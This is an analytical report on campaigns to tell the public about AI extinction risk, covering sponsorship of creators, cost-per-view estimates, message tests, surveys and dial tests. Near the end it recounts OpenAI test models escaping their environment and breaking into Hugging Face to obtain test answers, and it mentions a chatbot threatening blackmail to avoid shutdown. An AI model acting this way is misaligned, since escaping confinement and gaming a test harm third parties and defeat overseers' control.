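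ControlAI has a similar view of the public. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say most people have never heard the problem stated plainly, and advise, "Just tell the truth!" They also expect that a person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it, which makes reaching the public expensive. They would spend $16 million of the $50 million a year on advertisements. They put the chance of getting a ban on that budget at about 10%, a figure they say is mostly gut feeling.

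### Who pays, and what they get

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, has funded 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* invites proposals for YouTube explainers, daily news on TikTok and podcasts for general listeners. In September 2026, one of its three priority topics was how people could lose control of advanced AI.

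ControlAI is funded mainly by donations, according to the German Bundestag's lobby register. It asks individuals for gifts of $100,000 or more and isn't set up to take small ones. US law doesn't require groups of its type to name their donors publicly.

The Washington Post story doesn't give the price of either ControlAI sponsorship, but other payments give some idea of the going rates. Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety projects, paid one maker of short videos $2,000 a week. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for creators in San Francisco, covers flights, housing and meals and pays a stipend. In July 2026 nearly 60 people lived rent-free in Berkeley at a boot camp called Plz Don't Kill Us, on condition that they posted a video every day. Soares's institute paid part of the cost.

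The AI industry also pays to reach the public. Build American AI belongs to the network of political committees that technology companies and investors set up in 2025. In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against those companies, quotes a WIRED investigation that found marketing agencies offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat.

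Sponsors differ in how much of the content they control. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, a writer at the channel Rational Animations wrote the script for a cartoon with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and revised it through several rounds of ControlAI's comments. The cartoon presented ControlAI's own argument with professional drawings. Frame, by contrast, required only that 60% of a fellow's output deal with AI's effects on society, and videos about jobs counted.

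The boot camp's organisers went further and urged people to post about anything they liked. But Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the resulting videos for *Plz Don’t Kill Us* and saw none that argued against taking extinction seriously. No ban was needed, because the fellows lived among people who fear extinction, and creators who want more work have a further reason to agree with them. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of Frame's founders, reports that 60% of the first eleven fellows later received money or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups.

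An established star has more independence. Hank Green, who hosted the SciShow episode, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without a sponsor. ControlAI paid to reach his audience without securing his agreement, but someone who saw only the sponsored episode might think he is more worried than he is.

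The Future of Life Institute requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The description of an earlier SciShow episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, opens by naming the institute as a partner. But two influencers whom WIRED linked to Build American AI's campaign marked their posts as advertisements without naming the sponsor. Viewers of such posts know that somebody paid, but they need the sponsor's name to judge why. Even the name is of limited use if they have never heard of the group and can't find out who funds it.

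### A campaigner's podcast, a reported series and a short explainer

The campaigner John Sherman launched *For Humanity: An AI Safety Podcast* in November 2023. He worked in communications, for companies including Starbucks and Mastercard. According to PauseAI US (2024), a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, "his life was forever changed" after he read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* that March. Sherman's father negotiated nuclear arms control agreements, and Sherman grew up thinking that even the worst problems have solutions.

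Sherman came to the subject as an outsider, so he knows which parts confuse newcomers, and his position is clear from the show's title. The format's weakness is that people who choose a weekly podcast about AI safety are probably worried already. Doubtful listeners have no particular reason to expect the host to present the other side's best case.

*The Last Invention*, a series by the journalism company Longview, presents the same case as part of a larger story. Its episode *The AI Doomers* (2025) spends much of its first half on the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who hoped to defeat death and talked online in the 1990s about building superintelligence. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was among the most eager. He later decided that nobody would be able to control such a machine, and he now campaigns to stop it. Soares and Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI, make their arguments at length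 only after this history. By then, listeners have heard a good deal of evidence that these people do not simply dislike technology.

Longview's *The Last Invention* also gives 75 minutes to three kinds of sceptic in a February 2026 episode. As the series describes them, Ed Zitron thinks the AI boom is a con, Gary Marcus thinks today's language models can't reach general intelligence without new ideas, and Arvind Narayanan thinks AI is powerful but institutions will adopt it slowly. Another episode features Steve Bannon. In April 2026 the team released an interview that a campaigner would have had little reason to air. The man charged with trying to kill Sam Altman explains how he came to believe that somebody must stop AI, in a conversation recorded months before the attack.

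But the sceptics' episode, which provides this balance, came out fifteen weeks after *The AI Doomers*, and someone whose worried friend sent them a link to the earlier episode may never hear the later one.

*The Last Invention* also has sponsors, and it interrupts its case that AI could cause human extinction with advertisements for alpaca socks and Ground News, an app that compares how different outlets cover a story. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) reports that Ground News sponsored 1,863 YouTube videos in the first half of 2025, more than any other brand, so audiences are used to such advertisements. ControlAI's sponsorship is different because it pays for the subject of the programme, while Ground News buys a minute of airtime and doesn't care what the guests conclude.

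Ben Bradford, a former public radio reporter, produced a much shorter explanation. His weekly series *Are We Doomed?*, which NPR (2026) distributes, takes one threat per episode, from nuclear war to the Yellowstone supervolcano, and ranks it on a "Doom Meter". The AI episode, "Let's Design the AI That Kills Us All", retells the argument of Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) says she had long wanted a good short account but kept putting off writing one, and that she is thrilled with Bradford's.

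Her approval is good evidence that Bradford got the argument right, which a journalist could easily fail to do in 39 minutes. It doesn't show that the episode convinces anyone else. Bradford also made an episode about three predicted dooms that never happened, which gives doubtful listeners more reason to believe him when he takes a threat seriously. However, the remedy in the AI episode comes from Hamza Chaudhry, who works for the Future of Life Institute. Even an outside journalist may take both the problem and the solution from campaigners.

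### What a view costs

The simplest way for donors to compare such projects is by cost per view. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about $126,000 on its first video, including staff time. The charity later reported that the video had passed 10 million views, which works out to about 1.3 cents per view.

This measure treats a five-second glance and a full half-hour as equal. ControlAI assumes that YouTube advertisements cost about $9 per thousand impressions, or 0.9 cents each, so by this measure it would do better to buy advertisements than to make a documentary. To allow for length, Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, counts minutes:

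viewer-minutes = views × video length × share of the video watched.

Abramovitch estimated, for example, that people have watched 31.6 million minutes of videos by Rob Miles, whom many people in AI safety name as the first YouTuber they think of. He multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that people watch 33% on average. He found about $300,000 in grants over three years and assumed the same rate for ten, which puts the cost at $1 million, or about 3.2 cents a minute. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar, about four times the 8 minutes that, by his estimate, a dollar gets from either YouTube or Super Bowl advertisements.

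Abramovitch then multiplies the minutes per dollar by three scores: how influential the audience is, where a random person scores 1; how well the video conveys its message compared with an average Miles video; and how far the donor agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. He gave Miles's audience a 12. With the other two scores at 1, that turns 31.6 minutes per dollar into 379 "quality-adjusted" minutes. If he had given Miles's audience a 4, as he did Rational Animations', the result would be a third as large, at 126.

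The raw data also needed correcting. One creator replied that Abramovitch had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten and had tripled his costs, and that the right result was 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. The creator also said that people watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, far less than 33%. Abramovitch had invited corrections, and his method is at least open enough for people to find the mistakes. But Manifund, which published the estimates, also funds such videos. Mox, a San Francisco venue that works with Manifund, used a figure of 120 minutes per dollar to advertise a creators' fellowship as "attention arbitrage".

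Even perfect figures would measure only how much people watched. As Percy pointed out in reply to Abramovitch, YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently. A viewer may let a video play to the end because he agrees with it, enjoys being frightened or has stopped paying attention. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, but it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The cost per view fell enormously, but nobody knows whether the new viewers were better informed afterwards.

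Finding out would require a comparison group, which the Harvard survey also lacked. ControlAI does count actions, and reports that about 30,000 people have used its tools to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages. About 2% of its subscribers act when it emails them a request. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won the support of five to ten members of Parliament, or roughly one member for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This return is modest, but the estimate is more useful to a donor than a count of minutes.

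### The charge of paid alarm

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. When the Berkeley boot camp opened for applications, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Other critics think the money helps the industry. *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* accuses the ControlAI episode of spreading industry propaganda that distracts from present problems such as disinformation. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's power.

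The second group's criticism fits ControlAI poorly, because ControlAI wants to ban what the companies are aiming to build. Miotti and colleagues complain that AI companies now avoid the word "extinction" and soften their public statements, which would be odd if talk of extinction helped sell their products. A narrower version of the charge, made by political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and others, holds up better. They say that the safety movement promotes rules that would favour Anthropic, and two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who appeared on Beck's show, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he too sees a real risk that many campaigners are "too cozy" with the industry.

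Campaigners mostly don't deny that they are paying for a movement. At the boot camp, Transformer's reporter asked about the accusation that they were manufacturing grassroots support. One fellow said, "That does fit the technical definition." Another said that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whom to like. Campaigners can also argue that their opponents do the same and disclose less.

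A sponsored video's argument can be sound even though its creator was paid to make it. But most viewers can't check the argument, so they judge the creator instead. Even if the creator is right, viewers are likely to feel cheated if they learn about the payment from somebody else.

Conservative audiences are likely to hear about a show's sponsorship from someone other than its makers. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that donors worried about AI pay the salaries of reporters at outlets such as NBC News through the Tarbell Center, which also publishes Transformer. It acknowledged that the host outlets check those reporters' work as they would anyone's. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder made a video about an offer of payment. Worrall (2026), in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill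 Us*, relayed the story as "a tangled web of murky motives" to readers of a website that disputes mainstream climate science, many of whom already believed that scientists raise alarms for money.

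## The Seismic study and the case for starting with jobs and children

ControlAI and the Berkeley boot camp spent their money on telling the public about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and data to raise public concern about AI, thinks this is the wrong message to lead with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out Seismic's case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They too worry about catastrophe but argue that campaigners should begin with harms people already feel, above all to jobs and children, and then use the resulting public pressure to secure rules that also guard against the worst outcomes.

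### Eighteen messages, four at a time

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Some messages stated a risk outright, some appealed to what other people think, and some told a very short story, such as "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

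Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Everybody therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3), usually against different competitors. Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

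(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. The method's main advantage is that people can't rate every message "very important".

Jobs had the highest average score. Children also scored very well, and the three messages on that theme varied least. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The line about the therapist accounted for much of the mental health theme's low score, since the other two messages on that theme averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the tactic, though they acknowledge testing only a few of the many things a speaker might say.

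The study's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a little too strong. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. That finding is useful to a guest on Glenn Beck's show, whose listeners include many retirees.

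The only political difference Trippenbach and colleagues remark on is that weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This result fits poorly with the paper's title. An AI that helps somebody make a plague is a catastrophic risk too, and the weapons theme did better than inequality and mental health, which are harms people can see now. So the size of the disaster can't be the only thing that put people off the existential messages. Perhaps people find it easier to picture a villain using a weapon than a machine that nobody can control. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worrying world news raised the weapons scores. That is possible, but it would also give speakers a reason to use the theme.

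A more basic limitation is that the test only ranks messages against each other. A respondent has to put one message first and another last, even if all 18 would persuade them to sign a petition, or none would. So we can't tell from the scores how many people an extinction message would move, or whether it would put anyone off. The study also didn't give anyone an actual petition to sign.

Seismic's focus groups are a reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Many conservative listeners admire self-reliance and may well react the same way. A guest who starts with jobs would need to explain why retraining won't be enough, as Geoffrey Miller did in his speech.

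### The survey behind the test

Seismic had settled on jobs and children before it tested any messages. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States and four European countries. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) found that people expected AI to make almost everything they cared about worse. Those who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. Overall, though, roughly a third were hopeful about AI, a third fearful and a third in between.

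In this survey, 60% worried about AI's effect on human relationships, slightly more than the 57% who worried about its effect on employment. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child made friends with an AI. But Seismic didn't include relationships as a separate theme in its message test, and asked about children instead.

Later surveys in Europe found similar pessimism. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that most people in Britain expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"), a 2026 report by Futurion made with Seismic, found even gloomier expectations in Sweden than in the five countries.

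The researchers also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They asked respondents where they stood between each of 15 pairs of opposing statements, used a computer to sort the respondents into 20 groups with similar answers, and picked out five groups that were unusually worried about AI and unusually likely to take civic action. They concentrate on two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and often join protests. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are fairly affluent, follow the news, sign petitions and lean socially progressive.

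Neither group sounds much like the audience of Steve Bannon's War Room. Choosing an audience this way makes sense for a campaign with little money, but it gives a speaker on conservative radio little help.

### Three reasons extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak, all taken from research on other subjects. They say they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

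**People avoid thinking about death.** Terror management theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by pushing the thought away and clinging to beliefs that make life feel meaningful. On this account, a warning that AI will kill everyone makes listeners anxious by reminding them of their own death, and they relieve the anxiety by dismissing the warning or changing the station.

Seismic's own results fit this poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten the listener's life, yet that theme did comparatively well, especially among the oldest people. The focus groups kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after becoming deeply involved with chatbots. Participants were hardly avoiding the subject of death, though a child's death is different from one's own.

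The theory also predicts harshness, not only avoidance. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 study of how reminders of death affect people's reactions to those who violate their values. Researchers usually find that such reminders make people harsher. On War Room, a reminder of death might therefore make listeners angrier at AI companies, which would help a campaign against them. Because the theory can explain both apathy and anger, a speaker can't use it to predict which one to expect.

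**People underestimate exponential growth.** Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months, starting with a rise from 1 to 2. Someone who expects the same gain every six months will predict 11 after five years, but ten doublings give 1,024. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people make this kind of mistake. Listeners who make it when thinking about AI will believe superintelligence is a long way off and feel no need to act now.

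Some evidence supports this. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction to explain why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that a common answer was that AI is not yet a threat, and many respondents said other dangers were more imminent. But 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said people would keep it under control. A better feel for doubling wouldn't change those people's minds, because they doubt that even a more capable AI would cause extinction.

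If poor intuition about growth were the main obstacle, we might also expect people who know more about AI to predict an earlier arrival. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the relationship was weak. This doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because people who rate themselves as knowledgeable may not be good at reasoning about exponential growth.

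**People respond weakly to things unconnected to their own lives.** In a classic experiment on what psychologists call the self-reference effect, people remembered a word better if they had to decide whether it described them. A mother who hears about layoffs thinks of her own office, and when she hears about chatbots and teenagers, she thinks of her son. But she has no memory to connect with the claim that a superintelligence will take over the world's resources, so she forgets it or doesn't feel that it concerns her.

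This is the most convincing of the three, and a recent experiment tested something close to it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had some participants write a story with an AI system about their own life in a future where a distant risk had come true. Others read an ordinary description of the scenario or wrote about something unrelated. The risks concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity, both about as remote from daily life as superintelligence.

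The personal story made the risks feel closer than the ordinary description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a modest but real difference. Its effect on support for policies was less even, with a rise of 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The science funding result was no longer distinguishable from chance when the story was compared with unrelated writing.

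So a personal connection can help, but a speaker can make one without changing the subject to jobs. Miller did it by mentioning his toddlers, and a radio guest can ask a grandmother how old her youngest grandchild will be in ten years. Seismic's test doesn't show whether an extinction message that made this kind of connection would still come last.

### What search traffic can show

Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google search data as evidence. Between August 2021 and September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" started very low and grew unevenly. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and the British government's AI safety summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher after news of particular deaths, including Setzer's and Raine's. A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 coincided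 with a surge in searches about Raine.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. People google a death in the news to find out who died and what happened. A warning about the future gives them less to look up. Those who do search may type "will AI kill us" or the name of the guest they just heard, and data on searches for "AI extinction" would miss them. The peak in May 2023 suggests that people did look up the subject when newspapers covered it widely. A summit of governments was never much of a message to the public, so it is odd to count it as one that failed. The researchers call the search data illustrative and volatile.

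A better check is to ask people. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make such risks better known, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. The question doesn't mention AI, so anyone who writes "AI" or "robots" has thought of it unprompted. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose as follows:

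| Survey | Named AI unprompted |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With 300 respondents, chance can move such a figure about five points either way. The participants come from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the Observatory says that some of them don't take its questions seriously. But the same rough method has given a higher number every time, with the share rising from 15% to 24% between April 2024 and December 2025, while searches stayed low.

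The Observatory suspects the latest jump came from faster progress in AI and news reports about AI systems that went out of control in the summer of 2026, so we can't credit the campaigners with it. Whatever the cause, low search traffic in 2025 didn't mean the idea had stopped spreading.

AI as a whole has also become more prominent since the Seismic paper described it as low on the public's list. In a June poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). It is easier for an issue to be among a person's top concerns than to be one of a voter's top two issues, and AI still did badly on the second measure in the United States this year.

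### Whether worry about jobs carries over

Seismic's plan depends on what Trippenbach and colleagues call "spillover". People get angry about a specific harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, and politicians respond with safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules then also apply to more dangerous systems. The plan follows the example of environmental policy, where separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting cause.

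The suicides are a well-chosen example, because testing before release is a reasonable response to a chatbot that harms teenagers and could also catch a system that tries to escape. Jobs fit the plan much less well, because an AI can pass every safety test and still replace a bookkeeper, and a reliable one will replace her sooner. The obvious remedies for unemployment are money and work. Polling by The Argument, an online magazine, found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* reports that nearly 60% preferred federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for American companies to keep innovating.

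None of these measures would stop a company from building a system it can't control. A generous basic income might even make the race easier to accept, because people would have less to lose from it in the short run. So the theme that scored highest for mobilising people leads least directly to the rules Seismic wants. Trippenbach and colleagues see a similar danger with campaigns about children, which could stop at age limits for chatbots. They say campaigners have to deliberately make the link to broader rules.

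Some people seem to make the link without help. In Futurion's Swedish survey, many respondents saw AI mainly as a question of work, security and trust. Yet they prioritized liability for developers, emergency stops and independent evaluation before release over compensation afterwards. Sweden has strong unions and a generous welfare state, so Swedes may have less need to ask for compensation than Americans do.

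Seismic's focus groups suggest the same. When the Tech-Positive Urbanites talked about their jobs, they described a wider loss of control over their lives, which the Center for AI Safety advises speakers to listen for in its guide. But a worker who wants more say over her future could get it from a union contract or a tax on AI profits. The speaker still has to give her another reason to care whether engineers can switch a system off.

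Speakers may also be able to win agreement without starting with jobs and children. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulation, while their occupation makes no notable difference. People already favour measures against loss of control, at least when a pollster suggests them. They lack a reason to put those measures ahead of other issues, and Seismic hopes jobs and children will provide one. Testing this would take an experiment in which some people hear about jobs, others about extinction and others about neither, and all of them then say which laws they want. Seismic's message test didn't include the question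 about laws.

### Hearing about extinction directly

Several researchers have shown people a warning about extinction and then asked what they thought. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, the Existential Risk Observatory began showing news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item, and asking the same questions before and after. On average, 40% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This rise of 6.8 points is close to the 6.4 that Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard, where the audience started out far more worried.

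In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, including two from Fox News. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* gives these results, with concern measured on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Item | More aware of AI as a cause | Rise in estimated chance | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
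| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

(A second article in Time, by other writers, raised the estimated chance by only about 4 points.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's very blunt article, which called for an end to advanced AI development everywhere, raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction more than anything else did and showed no sign of a backfire. The Observatory attributes the weaker results for Fox to lower trust, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, but only 55% to 62% had some trust in Fox.

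Fox may still be a good place to explain AI risk. The people who watched the Fox video had signed up for a survey, and many of them distrusted the channel, unlike its regular viewers. If trust in the messenger matters most, a warning on Fox should work better on those regular viewers than one on CNN. The items also differed in content, length and guests, and each was tested on only 50 people, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

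Participants in all these studies could easily guess the purpose, because they listed possible causes of extinction, watched a video about AI and extinction, and then made the same list again. Like the Harvard survey, the studies also had no comparison group and no later follow-up. A pilot study by Wilson was even more exposed to participants' wish to be helpful, because it asked them how their own views had changed, which people judge poorly. After a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

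### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

One critic of the SciShow episode said it distracted from present problems, and others have long said the same of all talk about extinction. They mean harms such as racial bias and fake pornography. If they are right, a guest who spends an hour on superintelligence makes listeners care less about the harms Seismic wants to start with.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using much better methods than the Observatory's. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT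 rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, but people read only five headlines. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points.

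One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk gave lower ratings, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, to how much immediate harms would matter if they happened. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, the difference just missed the usual standard for a reliable finding. Hoes and Gilardi found no such difference in the larger third experiment.

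They had no obvious wish to help people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by someone who takes that risk seriously, criticizes Hoes for calling it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

The experiments apply to individual readers. Politicians and donors have limited time and money, and could neglect present harms even if the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and says questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy and public debate and found the complaint largely unsupported there too, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk.

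Another of Hoes and Gilardi's findings supports Seismic. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, although they rated the impact of both about the same. People who doubt that something will happen have a good reason not to sign a petition about it, so we don't need fear of death or trouble with exponentials to explain why they don't sign. If disbelief is the main obstacle, a speaker who only talks about jobs won't reduce it.

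The results also suggest that speakers can talk about extinction alongside the other concerns, since hearing about it doesn't seem to make people care less about them. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a sequence that starts with jobs and children and ends with catastrophe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

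## The 2026 dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, each participant turns a dial numbered from 0 to 100 while listening to a speech or a script. According to Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, the firm's equipment reads every dial once a second, and at the end of each sentence the moderator writes the group's average on a printed copy of the text. Afterwards, the moderator can ask people about the sentences where the average jumped or fell.

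The main advantage of dial testing is that participants don't have to remember their reactions. Someone who disliked a ten-minute talk may not know afterward which sentence put them off. *What is Dial Testing?*, a page by the dial-testing company Dialsmith, makes the same point with the phrase "memory stinks". The ddial responses are also anonymous, so one loud participant can't sway the others as easily as in a discussion.

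But an average can hide disagreement. If half the group turns the dial to 90 and half to 10, the average is 50, the same as if nobody had an opinion. The results also depend on what the moderator tells people the dial means. Engagious uses it for agreement in some tests and for liking in others, and the two ratings can differ when the subject is catastrophic risk. A grandmother who believes that AI may kill her grandchildren would agree with a sentence saying so but strongly dislike it.

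Engagious is a messaging firm whose president, Rich Thau, moderates monthly focus groups of swing voters that NPR observes. In May 2026 it brought together 12 people in North Carolina who had voted for Biden and then for Trump. According to Michigan Public's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (2026), the participants disagreed about many things but not about AI. One man wanted it "shut down" but thought that unlikely, and hoped world leaders would regulate it together. Thau noticed "a sense of a lack of agency", meaning that people were very worried but felt they could do little themselves. That summer, Engagious ran dial tests on AI catastrophe with conservatives and liberals, keeping men and women in separate groups.

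### Warnings from the people who build it

The firm planned to open the script for the July 28 and 29 groups with problems people already blamed on AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to take the catastrophic risks seriously. Engagious reports that liberals found this reason fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

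That result counts against one of the most common ways of explaining AI risk on the radio, which is to cite company heads who are worried about it. Geoffrey Miller also did this in his speech to nationalist conservatives.

Engagious doesn't explain why the argument failed, but conservatives had reasons to resist it. Steve Bannon had told his audience that these three men were horsemen of the apocalypse who wanted money and power. A listener who accepts that has little reason to trust them about anything, and distrust of AI executives extends well beyond his show. The argument also raises the obvious question of why these men are still building AI if they believe this.

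Engagious tested only these three executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who sells no AI, might do better, and so might Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked a fortune in OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company. Nobody has tested either man with a comparable group of conservatives.

The July result also casts some doubt on the Seismic Foundation's plan, which relies on concern about jobs and children to build support for wider safety rules. The July script started with present problems, and conservatives worried about those but still regarded the catastrophic part as conjecture.

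However, the July groups supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker who only wants to build support for those policies may not need to mention catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into its computers. The company had contained the attack but didn't know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later, OpenAI said the models behind the attack were its own.

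OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack. It used a publicly known model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and a more capable research prototype, and it had loosened their safeguards to find out the most they could do. It kept them in what it believed was an isolated test environment, but they got out onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also got into a handful of accounts on other services. Both companies' security teams noticed, and Hugging Face's team stopped the intrusion on its systems. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and took the prototype out of use.

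On his book tour, Nate Soares used to tell a milder story about a model that left its test environment to fetch a file. The Hugging Face incident is similar but had a real victim. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, and another company's security was between them and the answers. This fits Soares's claim that the danger is indifference, not malice.

The incident supports only part of the researchers' argument. It shows AI systems pursuing a goal by means their makers didn't want, in a place their makers thought they couldn't reach. But the testers supplied the goal, and people caught the models. A speaker still has to argue separately about whether anybody could catch a much more capable system.

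People who agreed on the facts disagreed about how to describe them. In late August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular "plain English" version in which secret AI civilizations rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, called it a mixture of the solid and the crazy. He also quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to Patel's language. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* goes further, denying that a rogue AI escaped and blaming "a chain of poor human decisions".

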